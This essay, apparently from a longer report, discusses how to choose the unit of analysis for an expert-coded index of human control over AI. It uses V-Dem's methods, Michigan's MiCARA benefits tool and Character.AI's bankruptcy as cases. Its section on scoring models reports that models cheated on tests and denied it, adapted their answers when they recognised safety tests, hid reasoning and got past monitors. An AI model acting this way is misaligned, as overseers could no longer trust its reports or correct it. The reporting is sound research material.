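# Choosing the unit of analysis for scoring human control over AI

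## What an index of human control would measure and how expert coding works

An index of human control over AI would score how far people can direct, correct or stop what AI systems do, and how far they still decide the outcomes those systems affect. This can't be measured directly. Neither can democracy, so political scientists use expert-coded indices, in which specialists answer fixed questions about each case and statisticians turn the answers into comparable scores. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, does this for 182 present-day countries. The country is a natural thing to score for democracy, but the designer of an index of human control over AI must first decide what counts as a case. Social scientists call this choosing the unit of analysis. The choice changes the resulting scores, as a piece of software in Michigan shows.

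### One benefits check, several answers

About 36 million Americans get help with groceries through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the states run and the federal government has historically paid for. In Michigan, a tool named MiCARA uses AI and fixed rules to check each case for errors before a caseworker approves it. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that 17,500 checks within three months found $150,000 in possible payment errors. The state says its eligibility specialists, not the technology, remain responsible for every decision. It has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly.

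Whether MiCARA is under human control depends on the unit being scored. Someone who looked only at the AI model would probably say it is, since the tool raises flags and approves nothing. For the agency that uses it, the answer depends on what caseworkers do with the flags. A specialist who has time to check a flag, and sometimes rejects it, controls the case, while one who accepts every flag has only nominal control. An outsider cannot tell which of these describes Michigan without the rate of wrong flags. The official assurance does not help much, because agencies give it routinely. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's benefits department gives the same assurance about a model it is testing to pick welfare claims for review.

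Using the firm as the unit of analysis gives another view of control. Nevada and West Virginia have both bought a SNAP error-checking product from the software company SAS, for about $1 million and nearly $900,000 respectively. If SAS changed how the product ranks cases, caseworkers in both states could receive different cases. Control at this level depends partly on whether either state would notice the change and could refuse it.

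At the country level, federal law is much of the reason states buy these tools. Most states with payment error rates of at least 6 per cent will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of benefit costs themselves, and Michigan's rate last year was nearly 10 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The main error rate leaves out wrongful refusals of eligible people, so a state could improve its rate while wrongly denying families food benefits. National institutions can also restrain the use of such tools. ACLU of Michigan's *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026) argues that the federal food agency requires caution with them and that Michigan owed it answers before the launch. South Africa's High Court went further and found an automated vetting system for a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, though the government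 has appealed, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains. Because a court can strike down a system that no clerk can overrule, the same software can deserve a high score for the country and a low one for the office that runs it.

### Control over AI, control over outcomes, and oversight

The definition of human control at the head of this section has two halves, and one can hold without the other. Most writing on "loss of control" concerns the first half, the power to constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the second and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. The goals may be set by one person, a company or humanity as a whole. To be in control,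 they must be able to revise their goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation must work towards roughly the same ends.

All of this can fail even if every AI system stays obedient. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence loses some control over its own purpose, though no AI gains any. People might also keep control over what they care about without being able to direct the AI systems around them.

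By this definition, control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody, so an index question has to specify whose control it is about. MiCARA may well give Michigan's government more control over its error rate while giving an applicant less control over her groceries, so there is no good answer to whether "humans" are in control of it. The first half of the definition is too broad to use alone, because a state that misses its targets due to a recession has also lost control in this sense. The second half therefore restricts the definition to outcomes that AI systems affect, so that an index of AI doesn't record recessions.

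Oversight is a narrower idea than control, though regulations often conflate the two. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them by timing and kind of activity. Control is operational, happens before or during the system's work, and prevents failures. Oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent harm only when combined with control, because a person who spots a problem must also be able to act on it. Including a human in the process does not guarantee control, since some systems include one only to satisfy a formal requirement.

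MiDAS, an earlier system in Michigan, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found that 93 per cent involved no fraud. The review was oversight, but it came too late to count as control for the people already accused.

Whether a person exercises oversight or control also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector exercises oversight if the line is treated as a separate system, but the same work counts as control if the two form one system, because the inspector is then a human in the loop. They treat the boundary as a decision for management to make and document. That is sensible inside a factory, but if an index let the organisations it assesses decide,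 they would choose the boundary that gives them the best score. The index's designer therefore has to set the boundary for everyone, which already involves choosing a unit of analysis.

### Does control drain away gradually?

Much of the interest in measuring human control comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour, the systems can run without people, and people's ability to steer them weakens too. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand over more to AI, and those that hold back lose out. Because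 money buys political influence and politics shapes markets, decline in one system spreads to the others. The end point is a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". On the way there, people might stay rich for a long while, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and growth could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. A gradual loss of control is so hard to detect because no step need look like an accident or a takeover.

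Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual scenarios sociologically thin. In his reading, technology drives society in these scenarios, and they include only the feedback that makes matters worse, leaving out people who see what is happening and fight it. He points to machine-breaking in the nineteenth century, strikes against AI in the creative industries, and institutions in Europe, China and the United States that differ enough for AI to develop differently in each. He expects trajectories that branch, reverse or jump.

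The main disagreement is over whether resistance can outlast competition. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think that the resisters get displaced. History supports Jedlička's claim that people will push back, but he grants that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues would predict. He also accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an upheaval interrupts them. Neither paper measures how strong resistance and competition are.

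An index does not need to settle this, and trying to would make it worse. It can assume that human control comes in degrees, can rise as well as fall, and can change differently in different places. It should also keep the amount of control people have now separate from their chances of regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses a 0-to-1 shorthand for effective human agency, reserves permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. A low score in one year would therefore not prove the thesis, and a recovery the next year would not refute it. Jedlička's argument raises a problem that no design removes, which is that published indices can help bring about the reality they describe. For example, a falling score might provoke a backlash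 that raises it again.

### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

V-Dem has the most developed procedure for this kind of work, and *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Most of V-Dem's questions that call for judgement are ordinal, meaning that the answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. One question concerns violence between civilians around a national election. A 0 stands for widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, a 2 for limited outbursts lasting a day or two in a small part of the country, and a 4 for no violence. The step from 0 to 1 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. A comparable question for the Michigan case might ask how freely caseworkers can set a flag aside, from 0 (never) to 4 (whenever they judge it wrong, with time to check and no penalty).

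Specialists called coders answer the questions. V-Dem groups its questions into surveys by theme, such as elections or the judiciary, and aims for five coders for each country and survey; the 2026 release averaged 5.1. It usually recruits seven or more because some drop out. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem disqualifies anyone with close ties to a party or to senior officials. The coders work alone. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly for their safety and partly because governments have reasons to pressure them, as AI firms would in an index of human control.

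Coders also report how confident they are in each rating, on a scale from 1 to 100. These confidence scores go into the measurement model, the statistical procedure that turns several coders' ratings into one estimate with an uncertainty range.

The main job of the measurement model is to deal with coders who use the same words differently. "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'", as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, put it. They suppose that each case has a true level *z* on a continuous scale. A coder perceives *z* with some error, whose typical size is σ, and she gives the rating *k* when her perception falls between two personal cut-off points, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. The chance that she gives that rating is then

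Pr(rating = *k*) = *F*((τₖ − *z*)/σ) − *F*((τₖ₋₁ − *z*)/σ),

where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, for example the normal curve.

Suppose the true level is 0.6, and Mary and Bob both have errors of typical size 0.5. Mary answers "mostly" or better when she perceives a level of at least 0.4, while Bob, who is stricter, needs 1.0. Mary will then give that answer about 66 per cent of the time and Bob about 21 per cent, although they are equally well informed and judging the same case. An average of raw ratings would therefore depend on which coders V-Dem happened to recruit. The model instead estimates each coder's cut-offs and reliability from how coders agree and disagree across many ratings, and adjusts for them.

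The result is a best estimate with an interval that holds 68 per cent of the probability. V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as real when their intervals do not overlap. With intervals this narrow, the rule is fairly lenient. If two cases were identical and their errors were independent, normal and equally large, their intervals would still not overlap about 16 per cent of the time by chance. Someone watching for a slow decline would want a stricter test.

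Pemstein and colleagues also tried versions of the model that tied each year's score to the previous year's, but dropped them because they smoothed away sudden changes. For example, Germany's high post-war ratings raised its scores on political killings for the years of the Holocaust, even though every coder had put those years in the lowest category. An index of human control built on a model that assumes gradual change would tend to show gradual change, which would prejudge the dispute between Kulveit and Jedlička.

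Differences between countries are harder to correct than differences within one. Most coders rate a single country, so a low score might reflect a bad situation or a strict set of coders. Bridge coding addresses this by having some coders rate more than one country over the same years. Coppedge and colleagues report about 600 bridge coders in one passage and about 700 in another. On the lower count, bridge coders make up about 12 per cent of all coders and rate an average of 2.5 countries each. Coppedge and colleagues find that bridge coding does not fully solve the problem.

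Anchoring vignettes fill part of the gap. A vignette is a short invented case containing everything a coder needs to answer the question, so two people who rate it differently must be using the scale differently. V-Dem first gave coders vignettes in 2015–16, when 599 coders rated 116 of them covering 31 questions. The following year, it gave 1,400 coders 224 vignettes covering 66 questions. V-Dem now has vignettes for nearly every question its coders answer. Vignettes suit AI especially well because few people know two benefits agencies from the inside, let alone two AI companies, but anyone competent to rate one real organization can rate an invented one.

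These methods cannot make up for missing evidence. An agency can easily hide how often its caseworkers overrule a machine, whereas even a secretive regime, as Coppedge and colleagues observe, cannot hide the existence of an election. If all five coders relied on the same press statement, they would agree, and their agreement would raise the model's estimate of their reliability. The interval around the score would be narrow even if the score were wrong.

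### What gets the score

The unit of analysis is the thing that receives the score. The unit of observation is the thing that the evidence is about, and it is often much smaller. V-Dem scores a country in a given year, but Pemstein and colleagues describe coders who look at bribes to election officials, at how women and men fare in divorce suits, or at opposition members who have disappeared. Researchers must also choose the level at which to report results. V-Dem publishes the same material by date, by year and by individual coder, and it can average countries into a figure for the world. Each level of aggregation loses detail. V-Dem's yearly figures weight each score by the number of days it lasted, so a country at 0.8 until the end of September and at 0.4 from then on would show about 0.7 for the year, a small decline even though its score had halved.

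The same choice exists with AI. A log of the flags that Michigan's caseworkers set aside is evidence about single decisions, but it could support a score for MiCARA, the state agency or, together with many other logs, benefits administration across the United States. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that the potential for disempowering users had become more common over time in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. Its unit of observation is the conversation, but someone could report such a finding for a model, the firm behind it or a country's users. Each version would invite a different comparison and remedy.

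There are five main candidates for the unit of analysis. A model is a trained AI system with particular weights and a version number, considered apart from any use of it. A deployment is a model in use, together with its tools, permissions, instructions and human supervisors, as when Michigan's caseworkers use MiCARA. A developer firm trains models and decides who may have them and on what terms, whereas the deployer, a state agency in Michigan's case, puts them to use. An economic sector includes all the organisations in one line of activity, such as banking or health care, and so captures pressures that they share. A nation-state adds the courts, legislatures and regulators that can overrule everyone else. To use it as the unit, the index's designer needs rules for what counts as a country, as V-Dem has.

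## Setting the tests that a unit must pass

Which of these five candidates to score depends on what the score is for. The designer should begin by stating, in a sentence, who will use the score and what decision it should inform. If Michigan's legislators want to decide each year whether to keep paying for MiCARA, they need a score for a single deployment. Researchers who want to know whether people are losing control over welfare decisions across the United States need a much larger unit, which must still exist in comparable form ten years from now.

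The designer should publish that sentence before any coder starts work. Otherwise, a firm with a bad score could easily argue that the index should have scored something else.

The designer then puts every candidate unit through the same list of tests. V-Dem's rules for what counts as a country are a good source for this list, because countries are harder to define than they seem.

### What V-Dem counts as a country

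Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Country Coding Units*, define a country as a political unit with at least some functional or formal sovereignty. They consider nine criteria:

- legal sovereignty, or a claim to it
- continuity with a present-day nation-state
- defined borders, even if imprecise or disputed
- a capital
- a person or body with executive power
- self-rule, at least in domestic affairs
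- a governing style or quality of democracy unlike that of the surrounding territories
- a constitution of its own
- no equal representation at the centre of any larger state it is subject to

Colonies fall short on several of these, but most still qualify because V-Dem looks for an "effective governance unit", a place that somebody governs separately from its neighbours.

When V-Dem decides which territories get their own scores, size and legal status matter less than how a place was actually governed. It scores British colonies one by one because styles of government varied so much across the empire that a single score would have made no sense. The Soviet Union and the Dutch East Indies were also vast, but each gets one score because its rulers ran it from the centre. Egypt has its own series throughout the Ottoman period, while Yemen has one only from 1918, because Ottoman rule had been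 more direct in Yemen.

V-Dem also keeps its units modular, so users can combine them as they like. Anyone who wants one figure for Israel, the West Bank and Gaza can average the three scores, perhaps weighted by population. If coders had given the three a single score, users could not recover the differences between them. This is the best general argument for scoring small units.

Continuity over time is harder. V-Dem treats Russia and the Soviet Union as one country although the territory and population changed enormously, and Coppedge and colleagues rightly call such assignments "somewhat arbitrary". V-Dem's series for Germany starts in 1789 with Prussia, which led German unification, and continues after unification. Piedmont-Sardinia played much the same part in Italy, but its series stops in 1861 and a new one begins for Italy. V-Dem compensates by publishing what each country contained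 at each date, so users can split a series where they choose. It also instructs Russia's coders to answer for the territory as it stood at the time.

V-Dem generally assigns territory that an army occupies in wartime to no unit. For example, it leaves Crimea out of both Ukraine's and Russia's scores after 2014. This keeps a government's score from depending on places it doesn't run, or runs only by force, but it also leaves people living under the most contested rule out of the data. An index of human control would have a similar gap if it left out AI tools that employees use against their employer's rules. V-Dem publishes a list of the places it does not code, and an AI index should also list what it leaves out.

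V-Dem's rules don't directly cover firms. Coppedge and colleagues say that they do not measure democracy in corporations, municipalities or school boards, in loosely defined communities such as transnational movements, or at the global level. They don't rule out measuring it there, but they say that other subjects may need other methods. A designer who scores AI firms therefore has to write new rules and cannot justify them just by citing V-Dem.

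### Seven tests

The most important idea to carry over is the effective governance unit, which for AI means that someone at the level being scored can exercise control. Nobody can direct, correct or stop "all AI systems released in 2025" as a group, so nobody could act on a low score, even though the group is clearly defined. The designer can check for this by asking a coder to name a person or office and one action they can take. For MiCARA, the coder could name a caseworker, who can set aside a flag, or the agency, which can switch the tool off.

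The unit also needs a boundary that coders draw in the same place. V-Dem allows imprecise or disputed borders, but it specifies which territory coders should consider. With MiCARA, one coder might include the caseworkers who handle the flags and another might rate only the software. They would then disagree about the score even if they agreed on every fact. An easy way to test the boundary is to give several coders a list of borderline items, such as the fixed rules, the caseworkers and the supplier's updates, and see whether they agree on which belong to the unit.

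Persistence matters because a gradual loss of control shows up only as a trend. Suppose control falls by 0.02 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, and each yearly score has a random error of typical size 0.05. The uncertainty of a straight-line trend through *n* yearly scores is then

0.05 × √(12 ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))).

With five scores, the uncertainty is about 0.016, nearly as much as the yearly fall. It takes seven yearly scores for the fall to reach twice its uncertainty, a common standard for taking a trend seriously. Quarterly scoring would shorten the wait from six years to about four, but only if each quarter's errors were independent of the last quarter's, which is doubtful when the same coders do the rating. A unit that usually disappears within two years is a poor choice for tracking slow change, unless the designer can join its series of scores to that of its successor.

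Coders must be able to get evidence about the unit, in bad cases as well as good ones. V-Dem chooses only indicators that it can measure across countries and over time. Organisations that keep good records of human overrides are probably more willing to share them, so an index that scored only those with records would make the whole field look better than it is. Before settling on a unit, the designer could pick a few units at random, including some that have never published anything, and count how many questions a coder could answer without relying on the organisation's own publicity.

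Then there is the problem of the British Empire, which is that differences inside a unit can swamp differences between units. Imagine two agencies with three AI deployments each. Coders score them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at one agency and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at the other, so the averages are 0.5 and 0.6. The share of the variation that lies between the agencies is

variance of the averages ÷ (variance of the averages + average variance inside the agencies),

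which here is 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.06), or 4 per cent. A single score for each agency would throw away nearly everything the coders had found out. If the scores were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at one agency and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the other, the share would be about 90 per cent, and the agency would be a sensible thing to score. A unit passes if the share is above half.

V-Dem's version of this test is slightly circular. A distinct "quality of democracy" is one of its criteria for a separate country, so V-Dem chooses its units partly by the quality it is trying to measure. In an AI index, a similar criterion would give someone a reason to split off a deployment because it scored badly. It's safer to define units by who has authority over what, and to use trial scores only as a check.

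Enough coders must know more than one unit, or nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a strict coder or weak human control. Two units are linked when the same coder has rated both, and connecting 20 units takes at least 19 links. If the units fall into two groups with no link between them, the ratings alone cannot show whether one group has less human control or just harsher coders, and the comparison depends on anchoring vignettes. Even 19 links would be fragile, since each might depend on one person's standards. With rare exceptions, V-Dem now has a coder for every country and question who has also rated another country, but that took years of recruiting. It has considered more than 30,000 people and enlisted over 5,000. An index of 300 deployments with five coders each would have 1,500 places to fill before any bridge coding, and many of the people who know a deployment well work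 for the organisation that runs it.

Finally, the scores should combine into scores for larger units. This requires weights, as well as units that neither overlap nor leave unknown gaps. V-Dem's units sometimes overlap. It gives Eritrea its own series even for its years under Ethiopian rule, but also counts Eritrea as part of Ethiopia from 1952 to 1993. Someone who weighted both series by population to get an African average for 1980 could easily count Eritreans twice. An index that averaged a score for MiCARA with a score for the agency that uses it would likewise count the tool's decisions twice.

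These tests conflict. The test of differences favours small units because they leave less room for variation inside them, while persistence and the supply of coders usually favour large ones. No candidate is likely to pass every test, so the sentence about purpose should determine which failures are acceptable. Michigan's legislators could do without bridge coders if they only wanted to follow one tool from year to year, but the researchers would still need persistence.

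### When a unit splits, merges, changes its name or is sold

AI products change hands and names much more often than countries do, so an index needs to set rules in advance for when a changed product still counts as the same unit. V-Dem's entries in *Country Coding Units* offer a precedent for each kind of change.

| Event | What V-Dem does | Rule for an AI index |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Continues one series when Swaziland becomes Eswatini in 2018 | Continue the series |
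| New owner, still run separately | Continues Hong Kong's series when China takes over from Britain in 1997 | Continue the series and record the date and new owner |
| Absorbed by a larger unit | Ends the series for Baden, a German state, in 1871 | End the series when the buyer folds the product into its own |
| Split | Continues Sudan's series without South Sudan, which starts its own in 2011 | Continue with the part that keeps most of the decisions, and start a linked series for the other |
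| Merger | Ends East Germany's series in 1990 and continues Germany's | Continue with the partner that made more of the decisions, and record the new boundary |

The principle behind the table is to follow the thing people govern, whatever its name or owner. Applying it takes judgement, and a bad choice can mislead. For example, V-Dem files Vietnam's history before 1945 under the Republic of Vietnam (South Vietnam), whose series ends in 1975. The series called "Vietnam" starts in 1945 with the North, so someone who downloaded only that series would miss more than a century of scores.

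Linking series prevents this. For example, a user can build a record for Kazakhstan across the twentieth century by joining the scores for the Russian Empire up to 1917, the Soviet Union up to 1990 and independent Kazakhstan after that. V-Dem plans to add links between predecessor and successor states, and an AI index should include such links from the start.

It also helps to score the old unit and its replacement over the same period. V-Dem scores the former Soviet republics from 1990, although the Soviet Union formally lasted until 1991. Suppose a benefits agency replaces one AI tool with another, and coders rate both in the month when both are running. If the old tool gets 0.6 and the new one 0.5, the replacement accounts for a drop of 0.1. Without the overlap, nobody could tell whether the drop came from the new tool or from a gradual change in how caseworkers behave.

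V-Dem sometimes goes further and asks coders for both successors to rate the unit that split. Experts on Rwanda and on Burundi both rate Ruanda-Urundi, the single territory that existed until 1962, so it can have up to twice the usual number of coders. When a firm splits in two, people who know either half could rate the original firm. They would also be bridge coders between the halves.

### Character.AI, whose service outlives its firm

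Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, is a good test of these rules because so much of it changed within about four years. It opened to the public in 2022. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology and rehired its two founders (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, puts the price at $2.7 billion. That same month, the company said it would make more use of other firms' models alongside its own, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). It shifted towards open-source models in 2025, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. In September 2026, Disney hired the chief executive, who according to Siegler took many of the technical staff with him.

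The firm, legally named Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the new chief executive as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The service stayed open. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the brand, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million and will keep the service running. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both sales need approval from the bankruptcy court, which has hearings scheduled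 for 7 and 8 December, and the firm expects to complete them around the end of December.

An index that scored models would have had to start at least one new series of scores along the way, while many users kept talking to the same characters. Google's licence also meant that two companies could build on the same technology and give people quite different amounts of control over the result.

If the index scored firms, the series for Character Technologies would probably end with the sale, since the firm is selling all or most of what it owns. The 2024 deal would be easier to miss because the firm kept its name and service, so under the table's rules its series would continue even though its founders had left. The buyer has almost no past to rate. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that it was incorporated on 13 November and that Character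 Technologies named the investor behind it, Octave Advisors, only after a judge insisted. Whether coders should rate Smirks and Pangs or Octave depends on which can order changes to the service, and the sale documents alone may not show that. An index of firms also needs to link the buyer's record to the seller's. Otherwise, a firm with a bad score could sell its product to a new company, and the product would start again with no record.

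The service has the most continuous history. It has a new owner, much as Hong Kong did in 1997, but it kept the same accounts, characters and chat histories, so its series should continue. The series should also cover the bankruptcy months, because the firm has kept operating the service and someone has been making decisions about it throughout. That makes Japan, which V-Dem scores straight through its American occupation, a better precedent than Germany, where V-Dem leaves a gap between 1945 and 1949.

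The boundary of the service will change, however, because accounts belonging to users under 18 will not go to the buyer. Dupré reports that the state attorneys general who oppose the sale count 2.1 million such accounts among more than 21 million American ones, or about a tenth. Suppose coders scored adult users' control over the service at 0.6 and minors' control at 0.3. The combined score would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57 before the sale and 0.60 after it, so the index would show an improvement although no user had gained any control. As V-Dem does for Russia, the index should publish what the unit contained at each date and, where it can, a second series for the part that stayed the same.

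Scores for the companion-chatbot sector or for the United States would continue without this trouble. The judge who made the firm name the buyer's backer, and the 42 attorneys general who moved to block the sale, would be evidence for the country's score. But a national series could continue smoothly through the sale without showing that a chatbot used by millions of people had a new owner.

### A blank scoring sheet

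The designer should fill in one column for each candidate unit and note the evidence for every mark. A 2 means the unit passes the test, a 1 means it passes with a repair, such as linked series or more vignettes, and a 0 means it fails. The designer should not add up the marks, because plentiful evidence cannot make up for a boundary that nobody can find. Coders should not rate a unit directly if it gets a 0 for control, boundary or evidence, although the index may still be able to report an average for it. How much a failure on the other tests matters depends on the purpose written at the top.

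Who will use the score: ____________________

What decision it should inform: ____________________

| Test | Question to answer | Model | Deployment | Developer firm | Economic sector | Nation-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Can a coder name someone at this level who can direct, correct or stop the AI, and how? | | | | | |
| Boundary | Do different coders include and exclude the same things? | | | | | |
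| Persistence | Will the unit, or a linked series, last long enough to show a trend? | | | | | |
| Evidence | Can coders answer the questions without relying on the unit's own publicity, even for bad cases? | | | | | |
| Differences | Does more than half of the variation lie between units? | | | | | |
| Shared coders | Do enough coders know two or more units to connect them all? | | | | | |
| Combination | Can the scores be combined upward without double counting or unknown gaps? | | | | | |

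## Scoring individual models

Researchers give different models the same tests, often before release, so coders would have better evidence for scoring models than for most other units of analysis. It is less clear what a score would mean, since a model on its own has no assigned task and no one supervising it.

### What a coder would rate

Coders can't rate whether anyone controls a model that nobody is using. They can rate how controllable it is: whether it accepts correction and shutdown, whether people can monitor its reasoning, and whether they can predict its behaviour. On V-Dem's pattern, the questions might look like this:

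| Question | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model stop or change course when an authorised person tells it to? | It often carries on or works around the instruction | Usually, but not if that means abandoning a task | Yes, even in tests that reward it for carrying on |
| Would a monitor catch the model doing something it should not? | Rarely | Usually, unless the model hides it | Nearly always, even when the model tries to hide it |
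| Does the model behave in use as it did in tests? | Tests are a poor guide | Mostly, with known exceptions | Yes, even when it can recognise a test |

Correction is hard to test because a model with no reason to continue will stop when told, which shows little. The tester therefore has to give the model a reason to continue, such as an unfinished task. Coders could also use goal-guarding evaluations, which check whether a model tries to prevent training from changing its goals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on goal-guarding in Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

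Honesty matters too, because people can't correct what they don't know about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

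AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is typically another AI model that reads a record of the system's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and AISI, recommended investing in monitoring chains of thought but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile.

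A model is less predictable when it recognises a test and acts differently because of it. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). At Anthropic, an investigator reviews each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. A coder would therefore know that the tests are a flawed guide, but not which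 way to adjust for this.

### Where the evidence comes from and who could code it

Much of the evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and alignment, and mentions outside testing by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Even when a developer discloses such problems, it still decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

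Outside evaluators provide a check on at least the leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 of them, but a small firm's model may have no outside tests.

Few people could code models well, but an index would not need many coders. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts. If 25 such people coded 30 models, with five coders per model, each person would rate six models and be a bridge coder.

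Finding independent coders is harder. V-Dem has a rule against coders with close political ties, and a similar rule about ties to AI developers would exclude many of the best-informed candidates. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, had authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes the dispute that followed when safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. Employees of AI firms could still help write anchoring vignettes, but they should not rate their employer's models.

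### A trend between models

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI's researchers tracked these properties in pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

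*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises the results. Newer models can solve harder mathematics problems without writing out their working. They are also better at leaving a particular point out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over very long texts. When researchers told them to break out of a weakly defended test environment, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

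These results show what models can do when asked, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release and with the safeguards off. The published escape rate also excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and including them would cut Mythos 5.2's rate by roughly two-thirds. A coder rating monitorability should use the published rate, because a refusal gives the monitor nothing to catch, but anyone estimating how often the model would escape needs the lower one. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each acknowledged in their own reports that a recent model is harder to monitor, which is consistent with AISI's findings.

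Only a score for models would clearly show a trend toward less monitorable models. If a benefits agency switched to a less monitorable model in the same year that it hired more caseworkers, its score might not change. Scores for developers and countries would mix the trend with changes in staffing, policy and law.

The index should publish the three answers separately. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If a model's score for accepting correction rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while its score for monitorability fell from 0.7 to 0.5, their average would stay at 0.6 and conceal both changes. The improvement would also be less certain than it looked, because researchers rely partly on monitoring to find out whether a model accepts correction.

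### Is control a property of models at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions "cannot be asked and answered at the levels of models alone". Their main example is phishing. The malicious part is the web page or attachment that the email leads to, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could only be sure of refusing to write phishing emails by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Because the model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones, most defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

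The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But their argument extends fairly easily to human control. A model that always stops when told to gives nobody control if no one is watching it, or if only its supplier can send the instruction. The coder who rates the model has no information about who is watching it or who can tell it to stop.

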